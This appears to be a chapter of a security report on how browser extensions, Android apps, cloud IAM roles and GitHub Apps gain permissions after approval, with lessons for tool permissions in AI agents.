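Unlike the Cyberhaven attacker, who hijacked a company's extension, the group that Koi calls ShadyPanda published its own and waited. In December 2025, Koi's *4.3 Million Browsers Infected* described five of the group's extensions that had worked normally for years, three of them since 2018 or 2019. The best known, Clean Master, had more than 200,000 installations and a "Featured" badge from Google.

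In mid-2024, once the five extensions had more than 300,000 installations in total, the group released a malicious update, which Chrome and Microsoft Edge installed automatically. The extensions then contacted a server every hour for new instructions, which they could run using any browser function available to them. They sent the group each user's browsing history, and behaved normally if someone opened the browser's developer tools to inspect them. Koi describes the update as silent and mentions no permission prompt.

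Koi's figure of 4.3 million infected users includes about 4 million installations of five other Edge extensions from the same publisher. The largest, a new-tab page called WeTab, had 3 million installations and recorded users' searches, clicks and visited addresses. Koi describes only two of the five as comprehensive spyware. It does not report that an update made any of them malicious, although all five had the access such an update would need. The evidence for years of harmless operation followed by a malicious update therefore concerns only the other 300,000 installations.

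Koi faults browser stores for reviewing extensions when developers first submit them but failing to monitor them afterward. The Cyberhaven case suggests that this is too simple, since Google's store reviewed and approved the malicious update. Reviewers can also miss hostile code in a first submission. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) describes a Chrome extension, submitted for the study, that was approved even though it secretly "liked" videos while displaying the time a user opened YouTube. Koi sells monitoring of installed extensions, so it has an interest in stressing what reviews miss.

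Microsoft removed the Edge extensions after Koi's report, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025). Koi warned that Clean Master and the other four extensions remained on users' machines after the stores removed them.

### Extensions that change owners

An attacker can buy an extension that already has users instead of spending years attracting them. QuickLens, an extension for searching the web with images, went up for sale on 11 October 2025, two days after its developer published it. Its Chrome Web Store page showed a new owner on 1 February 2026, who released a malicious update on 17 February. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ShotBird, a screenshot extension apparently from the same developer, also got a new owner that month and became malicious.

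The Chrome extension QuickLens had about 7,000 users and had held a "Featured" badge. Its update removed security protections from the pages users visited and tried to steal from their cryptocurrency wallets. The update also expanded the extension's permissions, according to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware*. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Chrome disabled the extension. Chrome would have disabled it only if the added permissions carried a warning that users hadn't already accepted.

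A change of owner does not by itself trigger a prompt. The developer Bailey makes this point in *Re: Selling your extension*, which examines an unsolicited email from a company that wanted to put its search product into Bailey's extension. A developer may be able to accept such an offer without selling the extension. Pantelaios and colleagues list developers adding someone else's code for payment as one way a trusted extension can become malicious.

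### What Manifest V3 prevents

Google announced Manifest V3, the current set of technical rules for Chrome extensions, in 2020. Under the previous version, an extension could download code from its developer's server and run it, so the store's reviewers might never see the harmful code. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) reports that Manifest V3 bans remotely hosted code and `eval`, a function that runs text as code. Developers have to include the extension's code in the package they submit.

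Manifest V3 closes an important route for hostile code. It also leaves researchers a copy of each version's code to compare with the previous version's. But it doesn't prevent a developer, or someone who has stolen a developer's account, from putting hostile code in the package itself, as the Cyberhaven attacker did.

An extension can also still download data that changes what its code does. The configuration file in the Cyberhaven attack specified the site to steal from, so the attacker could choose a new target without publishing another version. Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) describes a second configuration file, found on a tiny share of the affected machines, that contained web addresses for ChatGPT.

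Clean Master's package contained a JavaScript interpreter, a program that reads instructions and carries them out. The interpreter ran in the browser as part of the extension, while its instructions arrived from the server every hour. Koi says the group used it to get around the browser's restrictions on running outside code. The ban covers this technique, but a reviewer has to recognise what the interpreter is for.

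Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024), in *Manifest V3 Unveiled*, estimated that the new rules removed 87.8 percent of the browser functions they had linked to abuse. Yet they also estimated that 290 of 517 malicious extensions written for the old version (56 percent) could still work under the new one. An attacker evidently doesn't need many functions if an extension can still read and change web pages.

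### Six years of extension updates

Pantelaios and colleagues (2020) collected 922,684 versions of 209,653 Chrome extensions over more than six years, ending in April 2020. Of these extensions, 56.8 percent had only one version, and 1,681 had more than 50. As in the MCP registry, a small group of developers published a large share of the updates.

To find updates that had turned harmless extensions malicious, the researchers looked for extensions whose ratings suddenly fell and whose user reviews included words such as "scam" or "spyware". They then compared the code from before and after the ratings fell by hand. This took about two months for some 200 extensions and confirmed 45 as malicious.

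To search the rest of the collection, the researchers recorded which of 55 frequently abused browser functions appeared in the code that each update added. A program then grouped updates whose lists differed by at most three functions. The groups that contained a known malicious extension led the researchers to 143 malicious extensions. Of these, 64 were still in the store, with 2.46 million users. Malicious versions stayed online for 99 days on average, though most either disappeared within a week or lasted for months.

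These results don't show how common hostile updates are. Only 2,256 extensions had enough reviews for the first step, and the second step could find only updates that resembled known attacks. The collection probably contained more than 143 malicious extensions.

Olsson (2026) found hostile extensions from the timing of their updates. In Chrome Web Store data from 2022 to 2025, Olsson identified a campaign of 146 extensions whose updates followed the same timing pattern, although their code and named developers differed. Nobody had previously reported 65 of them, which had more than two million users. The attackers often published updates that changed almost nothing, because an extension can open a web page when it updates, so each update let them send users to a site of their choice. A person comparing the old and new code would have found very little to object to.

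Blocking all updates would also block the repairs that users need from honest developers, which arrive through the same automatic updates that ShadyPanda used. According to *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (2024), even with updates allowed, 60 percent of the store's extensions had never received one, and half of the extensions with known security flaws were still available and vulnerable two years after the flaws became public.

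### The value of asking again

Under Chrome's rule, an attacker who seeks more access risks losing the access they already have. An attacker who can publish a whole new package, as Cyberhaven's could, can add permissions to the manifest. But if those permissions trigger a new warning, Chrome disables the extension for everyone who hasn't already granted them, and the attacker loses access to those users until they agree. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) argues that someone who hijacks an extension is limited to its existing permissions because they can't change its manifest. The limit is real, but that reason seems wrong, at least for an attacker who can publish a new package.

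An honest developer's experience suggests how large that loss could be. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an update that asked for control of website settings such as cookies and camera access. Chrome disabled the extension and asked users to approve the change. About 50,000 users left within a few days, compared with roughly 700 on a normal day, and others asked publicly what was going on. An attacker would want to avoid losing users and attracting such questions.

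The same penalty gives honest developers a reason to request broad access at the start, which makes the rule less useful later. Users can partly correct this by withholding access to some of the sites an extension requests, which Chrome allows. If someone limits a colour-changing extension to one news site, a hostile update can't read their email. But they have to set that limit before the update arrives. If they have already allowed the extension to read and change every page, a change in its owner or code doesn't by itself trigger another prompt.

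## How do phones handle app updates that ask for more?

Phone users also approve an app once, and its developer then keeps changing it. Android sorts sensitive permissions into groups such as contacts, location and text messages. Once a user has allowed one permission in a group, an update can add others from that group without a prompt. The app keeps running with the extra permission, whereas Chrome disables an extension whose update triggers a new permission warning.

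### Android's rules since 2008

Like a Chrome extension, an Android app declares its permissions in a manifest. Android grants low-risk ones, such as internet access, automatically. Google classifies the riskier ones as "dangerous" and has changed the rules for granting them several times.

| Date | Rule for dangerous permissions | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | The user accepts the app's full list at installation and any additions before an update | Approval at installation survives on Android 5.1 and earlier |
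| June 2014 | Updates from the Play Store can add permissions within an accepted group without a prompt | Android itself now works in a similar way |
| October 2015 (Android 6) | The app asks when it needs a permission, and later requests in the same group succeed automatically | Yes |
| 2017 (Android 8) | The app gets only the permissions it has requested, but later requests in the group still succeed automatically | Yes |
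| 2020 (Android 11) | The user can allow some permissions for one occasion, and Android removes permissions from unused apps | Yes |

Under the original rules, a user had to accept an app's whole list of permissions or do without the app. When an update needed a new approval, some users agreed without thinking and others stayed on the old version, as Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020) describe in *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps*. As with browser extensions, this gave developers a reason to request extra permissions in the first release, and most routinely did so.

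In June 2014, Google changed how its app store, the Play Store, handled updates. Until then, automatic updates had shown explicit details of any new privileges, according to *Android no longer reveals app permission changes in automatic updates* (Goodin, 2014). Threatpost reported that the new version of the store had 13 permission groups, and that a user who accepted one permission accepted its whole group. Google said people with automatic updates "won't need to review or accept" additions within an accepted group (quoted in The Hacker News, 2014). Someone on Reddit tested this by publishing an app and then updating it. According to SC Magazine, the update gained permission to make calls and send text messages without the user noticing.

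Android 6 moved permission requests into the app, so a navigation app asks for the user's location when it first needs it. The user can refuse and keep using the app's other features. If the user refuses the same permission twice, Android stops showing the dialog, according to Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions*.

Android deliberately grants permissions automatically within a group. The Android engineer Svet Ganov describes this as the policy in *Grant only requested permissions not the whole group*, a change to Android's code. Before Android 8, apps got even more than the policy intended, because once a user approved one permission, the app received all the permissions in that group listed in its manifest. Google's Android Developers site explains that Android 8 corrected this but still grants later requests from the group "without prompting the user".

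Google also closed a loophole in how Android handled permission groups. If an update moved an approved permission to another group, Android would have treated the new group as approved too. Moltmann's *DO NOT MERGE (O) Revoke permision when group changed* made Android revoke the permission instead.

Since Android 11, users have been able to allow an app access to their location, microphone or camera "Only this time". Android also withdraws sensitive permissions from an app that nobody has used for a few months, if the developer built it for Android 11 or later. This happens without anyone having to review the permissions, and it leaves a hostile update to a forgotten app with less access to misuse. But an app that someone opens every week keeps the permissions it has gained.

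Google's current overview, Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, explains that permission groups reduce the number of dialogs, but it doesn't state that Android can grant added permissions automatically. Tests on phones show that Android still does this. In *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026) built pairs of test apps for nine permission groups and ran them on Android 16. The first version of each app had one permission from a group, and the update added another. Android granted the added permission in all nine groups, with no dialog or notification.

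The tests covered only one added permission per group, so others could behave differently. Location is the most likely exception. Since Android 12, users have been able to share an approximate location instead of a precise one, and an app that has only the approximate location generally has to ask the user before getting the precise one.

### A birthday app gains a second permission

Calciati and colleagues demonstrated the problem with BirthDayDroid, a real app that reads the user's contacts and lists upcoming birthdays. Its manifest includes this line:

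```xml
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.READ_CONTACTS"/>
```

When the app first needs the contact list, Android asks whether to allow access to contacts, and the user agrees. The researchers then played the part of a malicious developer and wrote an update that added a second line:

```xml
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.GET_ACCOUNTS"/>
```

This permission let an app list the accounts on the phone, such as the user's Google and Facebook accounts. The phone can install the update automatically. Because the app already has a permission in the contacts group, Android grants the second one without showing a dialog. The updated app then sends the list of accounts to the researchers' server.

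The user agreed to let a birthday app read contacts and never considered accounts. The settings screen wouldn't reveal the change either, because it shows permissions by group. According to the Android Open Source Project, a group typically appears as granted if the app has at least one permission in it, so Contacts would appear as allowed both before and after the update.

Google has since fixed this case. From Android 8, `GET_ACCOUNTS` alone no longer reveals a user's accounts, although Calciati and colleagues could still list them on Android 8.1 with an app built for an older version. A malicious developer could now add `WRITE_CONTACTS` instead and change or delete the contacts the user had agreed to let the app read.

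A user who does notice an added permission can't remove only that one. Akanji and colleagues give the example of an app that can already access photos and adds access to videos. Android's settings have a single switch for both, so the user has to give up the photo feature to block the videos.

Apple's iOS also asks the user when an app first needs a protected kind of data, such as when an update starts using the camera. Its categories can be just as broad. Permission to use contacts covers both reading and changing them, so an app that adds an editing feature doesn't have to ask again. Apple made calendar permissions more precise in 2023, when iOS 17 separated adding events from full access. An app that only has permission to add events must ask before it can read the user's calendar.

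### How often updates add permissions

Apps were already gaining permissions under the original rules. Wei, Gomez and colleagues, in *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (2012), followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions over at least three years. Developers added permissions far more often than they removed them, and 66 percent of the increases included at least one dangerous permission. In addition, 44.8 percent of the apps requested permissions they didn't need. The researchers chose popular apps with releases every year, so the results don't describe the many apps that developers abandon.

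In a broader study, Taylor and Martinovic (2016) took snapshots of the Play Store every three months for a year. In each quarter, 13.8 percent of updated apps asked for additional dangerous permissions.

Google's 2016 Android Developers guide, *Permissions and User Data*, reported that many developers removed permissions after first publishing an app and that the three most popular permissions were becoming less common. This can be true alongside the earlier, less reassuring finding, since some developers may cut permissions while others add them. Developers also have a commercial reason to ask for less. The guide cites an experiment in which people choosing between two otherwise similar apps were three times as likely to install the one with fewer requests.

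Permission lists also don't show some of the growth in what apps do. Calciati and Gorla's 2017 study and a 2018 follow-up confirmed, in a collection of 14,000 releases, that apps tend to request more permissions over time. According to Calciati and colleagues, this earlier work also found that apps slowly began to pass on sensitive information in more ways and made more use of permissions they already had. A prompt for new permissions would not reveal these changes.

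In a 2020 study, Calciati and colleagues examined 2.87 million app releases from two collections and compared each release's manifest with the previous one's. They counted an added permission as automatic if the earlier version already had one in the same group. About 17 percent of apps in ApkPure, an independent app store, had at least one automatic addition, compared with about 7 percent in AndroZoo, a research archive.

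The researchers emphasise the higher figure because people actually install apps from ApkPure. But much of the gap may come from the number of releases they collected, about 17 per app from ApkPure and only 4 from AndroZoo, which gave them more chances to catch an addition in ApkPure.

Akanji and colleagues also arrived at 17 percent, this time from AndroZoo. Of 2.24 million apps with several versions, 381,026 had gained a permission in a group they already used. The total came to 928,452 additions, but most of them probably gave the app no new power:

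| Addition | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reading storage, for apps that could already write to it | 177,685 | 19.1% |
| Images, video or audio, for apps with an older storage permission | 386,890 | 41.7% |
| Approximate location, for apps that already had the precise one | 47,818 | 5.2% |
| Everything else | 316,059 | 34.0% |

Calciati and colleagues point out that an app with permission to write to storage can read it anyway, and that precise location includes approximate location. The second row mostly reflects a 2022 change in Android 13, which replaced the old permission to read storage with separate ones for images, video and audio. Developers had to add these to keep features working. The study seems to count an addition once for each older permission that made it possible, so some additions appear twice.

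The 17 percent is therefore a reasonable measure of how often Android can skip the prompt, but apps become more powerful less often than that. Some of the remaining additions are serious. In 26,430 cases, an app that could check the phone's status gained the ability to make calls. In 1,057 cases, an app that could read text messages gained the ability to send them.

### What apps did with the additions

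A permission in a manifest does no harm until the app uses it. Calciati and colleagues analysed the apps' code and confirmed that apps used at least 56 percent of the permissions they had gained automatically. The researchers then ran 400 releases by hand while monitoring their network traffic, and closely inspected a few dozen of the most suspicious.

The clearest abuse was in Good Habit, a quiz app meant to teach children manners. Version 1.3 requested access to accounts on 9 August 2016. Two days later, version 1.5 added access to contacts, which Android would grant automatically. The app then sent the phone's entire contact list to a remote server as soon as it started. It is no longer in Google's store.

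Other cases were less clear. A keyboard app with more than 100 million installations gained access to the call history and contained code to send it to the company, but users couldn't reach that code from the app's main screen. At least 12 percent of the apps tested sent out the user's exact location. Their privacy policies disclosed this, but the researchers saw no reason why an app such as a currency converter would need such precise data.

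Malicious apps are slightly more likely to gain permissions within a group. Akanji and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least 20 antivirus programs flagged it. Such apps had 1.35 times the odds of having gained a permission this way, but the ratio fell to 1.05 after the researchers adjusted for the number of permissions each app requested. The ratio was 2.06 among apps with 24 or more permissions and below 1 among apps with fewer. More than 98 percent of the apps that gained permissions this way were not malware by this measure, so most of the growth seems to come from ordinary developers, as it does with tool servers.

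### Fewer prompts or more detail

Google defends permission groups by arguing that people can't manage dozens of separate permissions. Android skips the dialog when the user has already granted another permission in the same group. Android 6 had 24 dangerous permissions in nine groups, so an app that wanted all of them would produce at most nine dialogs, and Android would grant the other 15 permissions automatically. Larger groups mean fewer dialogs, but they also let apps gain more permissions without asking. Giving each permission its own group would prevent this, but users would see many more dialogs.

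Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), tested whether people noticed and understood the detailed permission lists that Android then showed at installation. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory. Only 17 percent of each group paid attention to the permissions, and 42 percent of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed. The survey showed each person three permission warnings and asked what each allowed an app to do, for example whether permission to read the calendar included editing it. Only 3 percent answered all three correctly.

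These results are strong evidence against showing people long lists of permissions at installation, when they are trying to get an app working. They are weaker evidence against a short question about one change, which the study didn't test. People might read "Allow this birthday app to edit your contacts?" more carefully than a list of ten items.

Akanji and colleagues wrote an app that compared other apps' permissions before and after each update and notified the user of additions without blocking them. They ran it for 96 days on a phone with 214 apps, and it reported 23 additions in 13 apps, or about one every four days. Three of those apps had more than a billion installations each. Users should be able to tolerate notifications at that rate, but the trial involved only one phone and didn't measure whether people would read the notifications or act on them.

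Google also limits which apps may hold some permissions. Since October 2018, its store has restricted access to text messages and call logs mainly to apps that the user has chosen as the default for messages, calls or voice assistance. This protects people who never read a prompt, but only where Google can enforce its store rules. Calciati and colleagues note that the policy doesn't apply to other app stores.

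A permission notice can be useful even if most people don't read it. About 20 percent of the laboratory participants in the 2012 study knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well, and Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect others by writing reviews. When Android adds a permission silently, even careful users can't warn others about it unless they inspect the app's manifest.

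## How do cloud permissions grow without anyone granting them?

An Android app can gain a permission within a group only when its developer publishes an update. In a cloud account, where companies rent computing and storage, a program can gain powers without anyone updating it or editing its settings, because the cloud provider defines what many permissions include and keeps adding to them.

### Identities, policies and actions

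Cloud providers control access through identity and access management (IAM). An identity is a user account or a program with its own credentials. A policy lists which actions an identity may take on which resources.

Suppose a company stores its sales reports with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and a program reads them every month to draw charts. AWS's storage service, S3, keeps files as "objects" in containers called buckets. The program could work with this policy:

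```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::sales-reports/*"
  }]
}
```

`s3:GetObject` is the permission to read an object. The asterisk matches any text, so the policy covers every report in the bucket, including next month's. The date is the version of the policy language, so it stays the same when someone edits the policy.

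When the program asks for a report, AWS checks the identity, the action and the resource against the policies that apply. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) explains that AWS refuses every request by default. A request succeeds only if at least one policy statement allows it and none denies it. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure bundle permissions into roles, which administrators assign to people and programs.

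### Policies that the provider edits

Writing a separate policy for every job takes time, so cloud providers offer ready-made ones. AWS (2015) introduced its managed policies in February 2015 to replace a set of policy templates. When AWS edits a managed policy, the change applies to every user, group and role that has the policy, in every customer's account. Customers can't edit these policies. AWS says it is most likely to update a managed policy when it launches a new service or adds operations to an existing service.

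AWS adds permissions to existing managed policies because, it says, an addition doesn't disrupt any feature. Removing a permission could break a program that depends on it, so AWS may instead create a new policy with fewer permissions and mark the old one as deprecated. This approach protects customers from outages, but existing managed policies tend to grow as a result. Developers apply the same backward-compatibility test to tool servers.

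Google Cloud also updates its predefined roles automatically. Each role has a version tag, but for predefined roles the tag is always `AA==`. A company that saved the tag when it approved a role therefore couldn't use it to detect permissions that Google added later. The tag does change when someone edits a custom role, which the customer defines.

In January 2026, Google Cloud emailed customers that it would add permissions to the Admin, Editor and Viewer roles of several services on 29 March (Google Cloud, 2026, republished on a blog). Google said that "role grants will not be affected" and that everyone with these roles would automatically gain the new permissions. Both statements are true if a grant is only the name of a role, but an administrator who had approved the old list of permissions might reasonably say that the grant had changed.

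Customers got the new permissions automatically unless they built a custom role or wrote a policy denying them. Google Cloud (2026) later postponed the change to 30 September, citing customer feedback, to give organisations more time to check it. The permissions are still allowed by default, but eight months' notice gives a careful administrator a real chance to refuse them, which few of the agent products described earlier offer.

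### The AWS support role in December 2021

A provider can also add a permission by mistake. AWS systems investigate problems in customers' accounts through a support role, which gets its permissions from a managed policy called `AWSSupportServiceRolePolicy`. According to AWS (2021), this policy "inadvertently" included `s3:GetObject` from 23:48 UTC on 21 December 2021 until 08:23 UTC the next day. Until AWS reversed the change, the support role had permission to read the contents of customers' stored objects.

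AWS stated that the permissions "were not and could not be used". Only a tightly controlled set of support systems can take on the role, and AWS said these systems have no function for reading S3 objects. The role had gained a permission without a tool to use it, whereas in the tracker example the account had permission to delete issues from the start and the agent could do so only once a tool was added.

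The addition took effect without any approval or action from customers. AWS pointed out that changes to its managed policies are public and that S3 access logs and CloudTrail, its activity log, record access to objects. However, both kinds of object logging are off by default, and a customer who hadn't turned either on had to rely on AWS's account of what happened. There is no evidence that the account is wrong. AWS said it was adding safeguards to stop the support policy from granting access to data again.

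AWS has continued to expand the policy intentionally. On 8 December 2025, it added 145 permissions to help solve customers' billing, administrative and technical problems, according to the documentation for its China regions. Many of these permissions may be harmless, but few customers are likely to have read them all.

### Wildcards and future actions

A customer that writes its own policy can still give an identity permission to take actions that don't exist yet. If the company in the example had written `s3:*` instead of `s3:GetObject`, its charting program could take every action S3 offers on those reports, including deleting them. If AWS later added an S3 action that applies to the same resources, the program could take that action too, without any change to the policy's text.

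Azure's Contributor role can gain permissions without a new grant because its list of allowed actions is a single asterisk. According to Microsoft's *Understand Azure role definitions*, the asterisk includes actions that Microsoft defines in the future. A second list, `NotActions`, subtracts a few powers, such as granting other people access. Like any denylist, it doesn't cover new actions until someone adds them. It also doesn't prohibit the actions it lists, because another role can still grant them to the same user.

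A narrower wildcard has the same problem on a smaller scale. Microsoft's *Azure custom roles* lists five permissions for exporting billing data and shows that `Microsoft.CostManagement/exports/*` can replace them all. The wildcard would also cover any export permission that Microsoft adds later, so Microsoft recommends listing actions explicitly. But Azure has thousands of permissions, and wildcards save a lot of typing. An example role on the same page, for monitoring and restarting virtual machines, uses them in seven of its 11 entries.

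Microsoft prevented one large expansion of this kind. Azure's roles originally covered only management actions, such as creating or deleting a storage container, but not reading the files inside it. When Microsoft extended roles to cover data, it put the new actions in a separate field, `DataActions`, so existing roles with an asterisk in `Actions` didn't gain access to files.

The separation between management and data actions has a gap. In Microsoft's example, Alice has the Owner role, which allows every management action but no data actions. She can't read the files directly, but she can retrieve the storage account's access keys and use them to read the files.

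### Permissions that nobody removes

Permissions also pile up through the scope creep described earlier, for example when a program keeps its write access after a one-off data transfer. Each new policy adds to what the program can already do. If *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the sets of requests that its policies allow, and *D* is the set that any policy denies, then its effective permissions are

*E* = (*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ …) \ *D*

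Attaching another policy that only allows actions can enlarge *E* or leave it unchanged. To shrink *E*, someone has to remove a policy, narrow one or add a denial.

People also have more reason to add permissions than to remove them, because a missing permission causes errors and complaints, while an unnecessary one causes no error. In February 2026, Google Cloud's *IAM release notes* announced the general release of a feature that lets people grant themselves missing permissions from the error message. Presumably it works only for those with authority to change access, but each permission they add this way is still one more that somebody has to remember to remove.

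Since September 2024, Google has also offered a partial remedy, Privileged Access Manager, which grants extra permissions for a limited time. With it, the access for the data transfer could expire automatically.

AWS and Google both report permissions that nobody uses. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer updates* describes an analyser that continuously looks for permissions that users and roles have but don't use. A security team can start with the accounts that have the most unused access. These reports help with old permissions, but they can't prevent a new one from taking effect. They also measure use rather than need, so a permission needed only to restore backups after data loss may look unnecessary.

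The underlying records can also be wrong. In June 2022, Google Cloud mistakenly recorded certain routine actions as use of a service account (an account for a program) and all its keys, even if nobody had used them. Google corrected the fault, but the false "last used" dates remained until someone next used the account or key. So an account abandoned years earlier could still show June 2022 as its last use.

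### Stored versions and upper limits

A customer can stop the provider's edits from reaching its programs by managing the policy itself. AWS's *Choose between managed policies and inline policies* explains that AWS stores up to five versions of a customer-managed policy, and the customer can return to an earlier one. Google Cloud's *IAM permissions change log* states that Google doesn't automatically add new permissions to custom roles.

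The customer then has to maintain the custom role. If Google adds a feature that needs a new permission, people with that role can't use the feature until someone adds the permission. Google Cloud recommends noting which predefined role a custom role was based on and checking the original regularly for changes. Some permissions aren't available in custom roles, and an organisation can define only 300 custom roles, plus 300 in each project. For a small team, accepting Google's updates may well be more sensible.

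Even a policy the customer owns can grant more permissions over time if it contains a wildcard, because the wildcard can match actions that AWS adds later, while the stored versions of the policy stay identical. AWS offers a tool that downloads the current list of AWS services and actions, compares it with the previous list and notifies the customer of any differences. Someone still has to work out which policies a new action affects.

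An upper limit restricts an identity whatever its other policies allow. On AWS, an administrator can set a permissions boundary, which works as a second list that a request must also satisfy. For policies attached to the identity, the effective permissions become roughly

*E* = ((*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ …) ∩ *B*) \ *D*

where *B* is the set of requests inside the boundary. Suppose the charting program has a managed policy, and its boundary allows only `s3:GetObject` on the sales reports. If AWS adds a deletion permission to the policy, the program still can't delete anything. But if the boundary itself contains `s3:*`, the limit rises with every new S3 action.

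Google's deny policies, generally available since October 2022, block specific permissions regardless of a user's roles, so they work best against permissions the administrator already knows about. Its principal access boundaries, available since December 2024, limit which resources an identity may reach. They can block only the permissions that their "enforcement version" covers, so an administrator has to keep them up to date as well. Google released a third version in May 2025.

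### Comparing two policies automatically

Reading two versions of a policy side by side doesn't always show which allows more. Backes and colleagues, all at AWS, built a tool called Zelkova that can prove it. They illustrate the method with two policies for a university course, simplified here:

```text
Policy X
  allow students             to read cs240/Exam.pdf
  allow teaching assistants  to read cs240/Exam.pdf and cs240/Answer.pdf

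Policy Y
  allow everyone             to read cs240/*
  deny  students             to read cs240/Answer.pdf
```

Y might look stricter, because it is the only one with a denial. Zelkova turns each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. If *p* is the person and *r* the file, and we leave out the action because it is always reading, the formulas are:

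*X* = (*p* = student ∧ *r* = Exam) ∨ (*p* = assistant ∧ (*r* = Exam ∨ *r* = Answer))

*Y* = (*r* is in cs240) ∧ ¬(*p* = student ∧ *r* = Answer)

Zelkova checks whether Y allows anything that X does not by using an SMT solver to look for a request that makes *Y* ∧ ¬*X* true. An SMT solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist. Here, many requests satisfy the formula. For example, under Y a stranger could read the exam, and a student could read `ClassRoster.pdf`, a file that does not appear in X.

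| Request | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| A student reads the exam | Allowed | Allowed |
| A student reads the answers | Refused | Refused |
| An assistant reads the answers | Allowed | Allowed |
| A student reads the class roster | Refused | Allowed |
| A stranger reads the exam | Refused | Allowed |

The reverse formula, *X* ∧ ¬*Y*, has no solution. X allows access only to files in cs240 and never lets students read the answers, so Y allows everything X does. Access therefore expands only when Y replaces X.

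Zelkova compares two policies and reports whether the first is less permissive than the second, more permissive, equivalent, or incomparable, which means that each allows something the other refuses. If it can't handle part of a policy or runs out of time, it returns "unknown". In a sample of a million queries, 99 percent took less than 160 milliseconds. In 2018, AWS was running the tool millions of times a day, for example to show customers which of their storage buckets were public.

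In November 2023, AWS launched the "no new access" check, which lets customers compare their own policies directly. In an example from *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the existing policy lets users start and stop virtual machines tagged with their own name as owner. The new policy lists the same two actions but omits the owner condition. The check returns FAIL because users could now stop other people's machines, a change that a comparison of the action lists would miss.

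A company can also compare every new policy with a fixed reference policy that sets the most access it will permit. This stops small increases from adding up beyond that limit, as they might if the company compared each policy only with the previous version and someone approved each step. The check treats all new access alike, so AWS offers a second one that looks for specific actions, such as turning off the activity log.

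Neither check protects a customer from every way permissions can grow. According to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, running a check while editing a policy is optional, and AWS charges for each check for new access. A customer could compare the old and new text of an AWS-managed policy, but only after the new version had taken effect.

Wildcards also limit what Zelkova can detect. It treats action names as text, so replacing a list of S3 actions with `s3:*` should count as new access even if the list was complete that day. But once the company accepts the wildcard, a new S3 action doesn't change the comparison's result, because `s3:*` already matched its name.

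Actual access also usually depends on several policies at once. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a later tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, that analyses AWS's policy types together, including permissions boundaries.

### GitHub Apps

A GitHub App is a program that an account owner installs to work on the account's repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, for example to test new code. The app's developer sets each kind of permission to "No access", "Read-only" or "Read and write". If the developer later asks for more access to repositories or to an organisation, each account that has installed the app must approve the addition before it takes effect there, according to GitHub. Removals take effect immediately.

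AWS does the reverse, for good reason. Removing a permission from a shared policy can break programs that thousands of customers wrote, whereas a developer who gives one up mostly risks breaking their own app.

GitHub explains that if an account owner doesn't approve the request, the app keeps its old permissions, although some features may not work. Chrome would disable an extension whose new permissions weren't approved. An owner who misses GitHub's email loses only the new features, and the developer has less reason to ask for every permission at the start. The developer can attach a note explaining the request and receive an automatic message when an account accepts, so the app can turn on a new feature for that account alone.

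As with browser extensions, the rule doesn't cover new uses of existing access, so an app that can already write to a repository can start changing different files without new approval.

GitHub's instructions are also inconsistent about permissions that concern a user's personal account. According to the page for developers, GitHub emails each user, but according to the page for owners, GitHub sends no notification and the app asks the user to authorise it again. Either way, the new permission doesn't work until the user agrees.

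## Which of these lessons carry over to agents?

Browsers, phones, cloud accounts and GitHub all let a program gain new permissions after it has been approved. They differ in who notices the new permissions and in what happens while someone decides whether to accept them.

| System | Unit of permission | Who detects growth | Does the old grant keep working? | What escapes detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
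| Browser extensions | A browser function or a set of websites | The browser, before it turns on the update | Yes in Firefox; Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts | New uses of existing access; changes of owner |
| Android apps | In practice, a group of permissions | Android, when an app asks for a new group | Yes, and it extends to the rest of the group | Additions within a group |
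| Cloud IAM | An action on a resource | The customer, if it compares policies | Yes, and it grows when the provider edits a shared policy | Future actions that a wildcard covers |
| GitHub Apps | Read or write access to one kind of data | GitHub, before the addition takes effect | Yes | New uses of existing access |
| MCP tools | Usually a server or a tool name | The client, if its developer built a check | Usually, and default-allow products add new tools to it | Widened arguments, where clients match names; hidden behaviour changes |

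### What carries over

Chrome and GitHub compare new permissions with those already granted before the new ones take effect. AWS customers can check a managed policy for changes only after AWS has made them, and the Android monitor that Akanji and colleagues built reports a new permission only after the update is on the phone. An MCP client can make the comparison in advance, as Chrome does, because it receives a new tool list before the model does. In the tracker example, a client that had saved the list from week one could have withheld `delete_issue` and `share_file` from the model.

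The agent should keep the tools it already has while an administrator decides. Firefox and GitHub allow this, but Maddock lost about 50,000 users because of Chrome's stricter rule. If the agent stops working, the administrator is also under pressure to approve the change quickly.

For new tools, a client can copy GitHub's approach fairly easily, since it only has to hide them. Changed tools are harder to handle. Firefox can keep an old version running because it has the old package, and GitHub enforces permissions on its own servers. The client of a remote tool server can do neither. It can keep showing the model the old definition of `search_issues` and block calls that don't fit it, but each call still runs the vendor's new code.

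The older systems also show how a broad grant lets permissions grow unnoticed. Chrome doesn't prompt for anything that a wider grant already covers. Approving a tool server by name is broader still, because it can cover every tool the vendor later adds.

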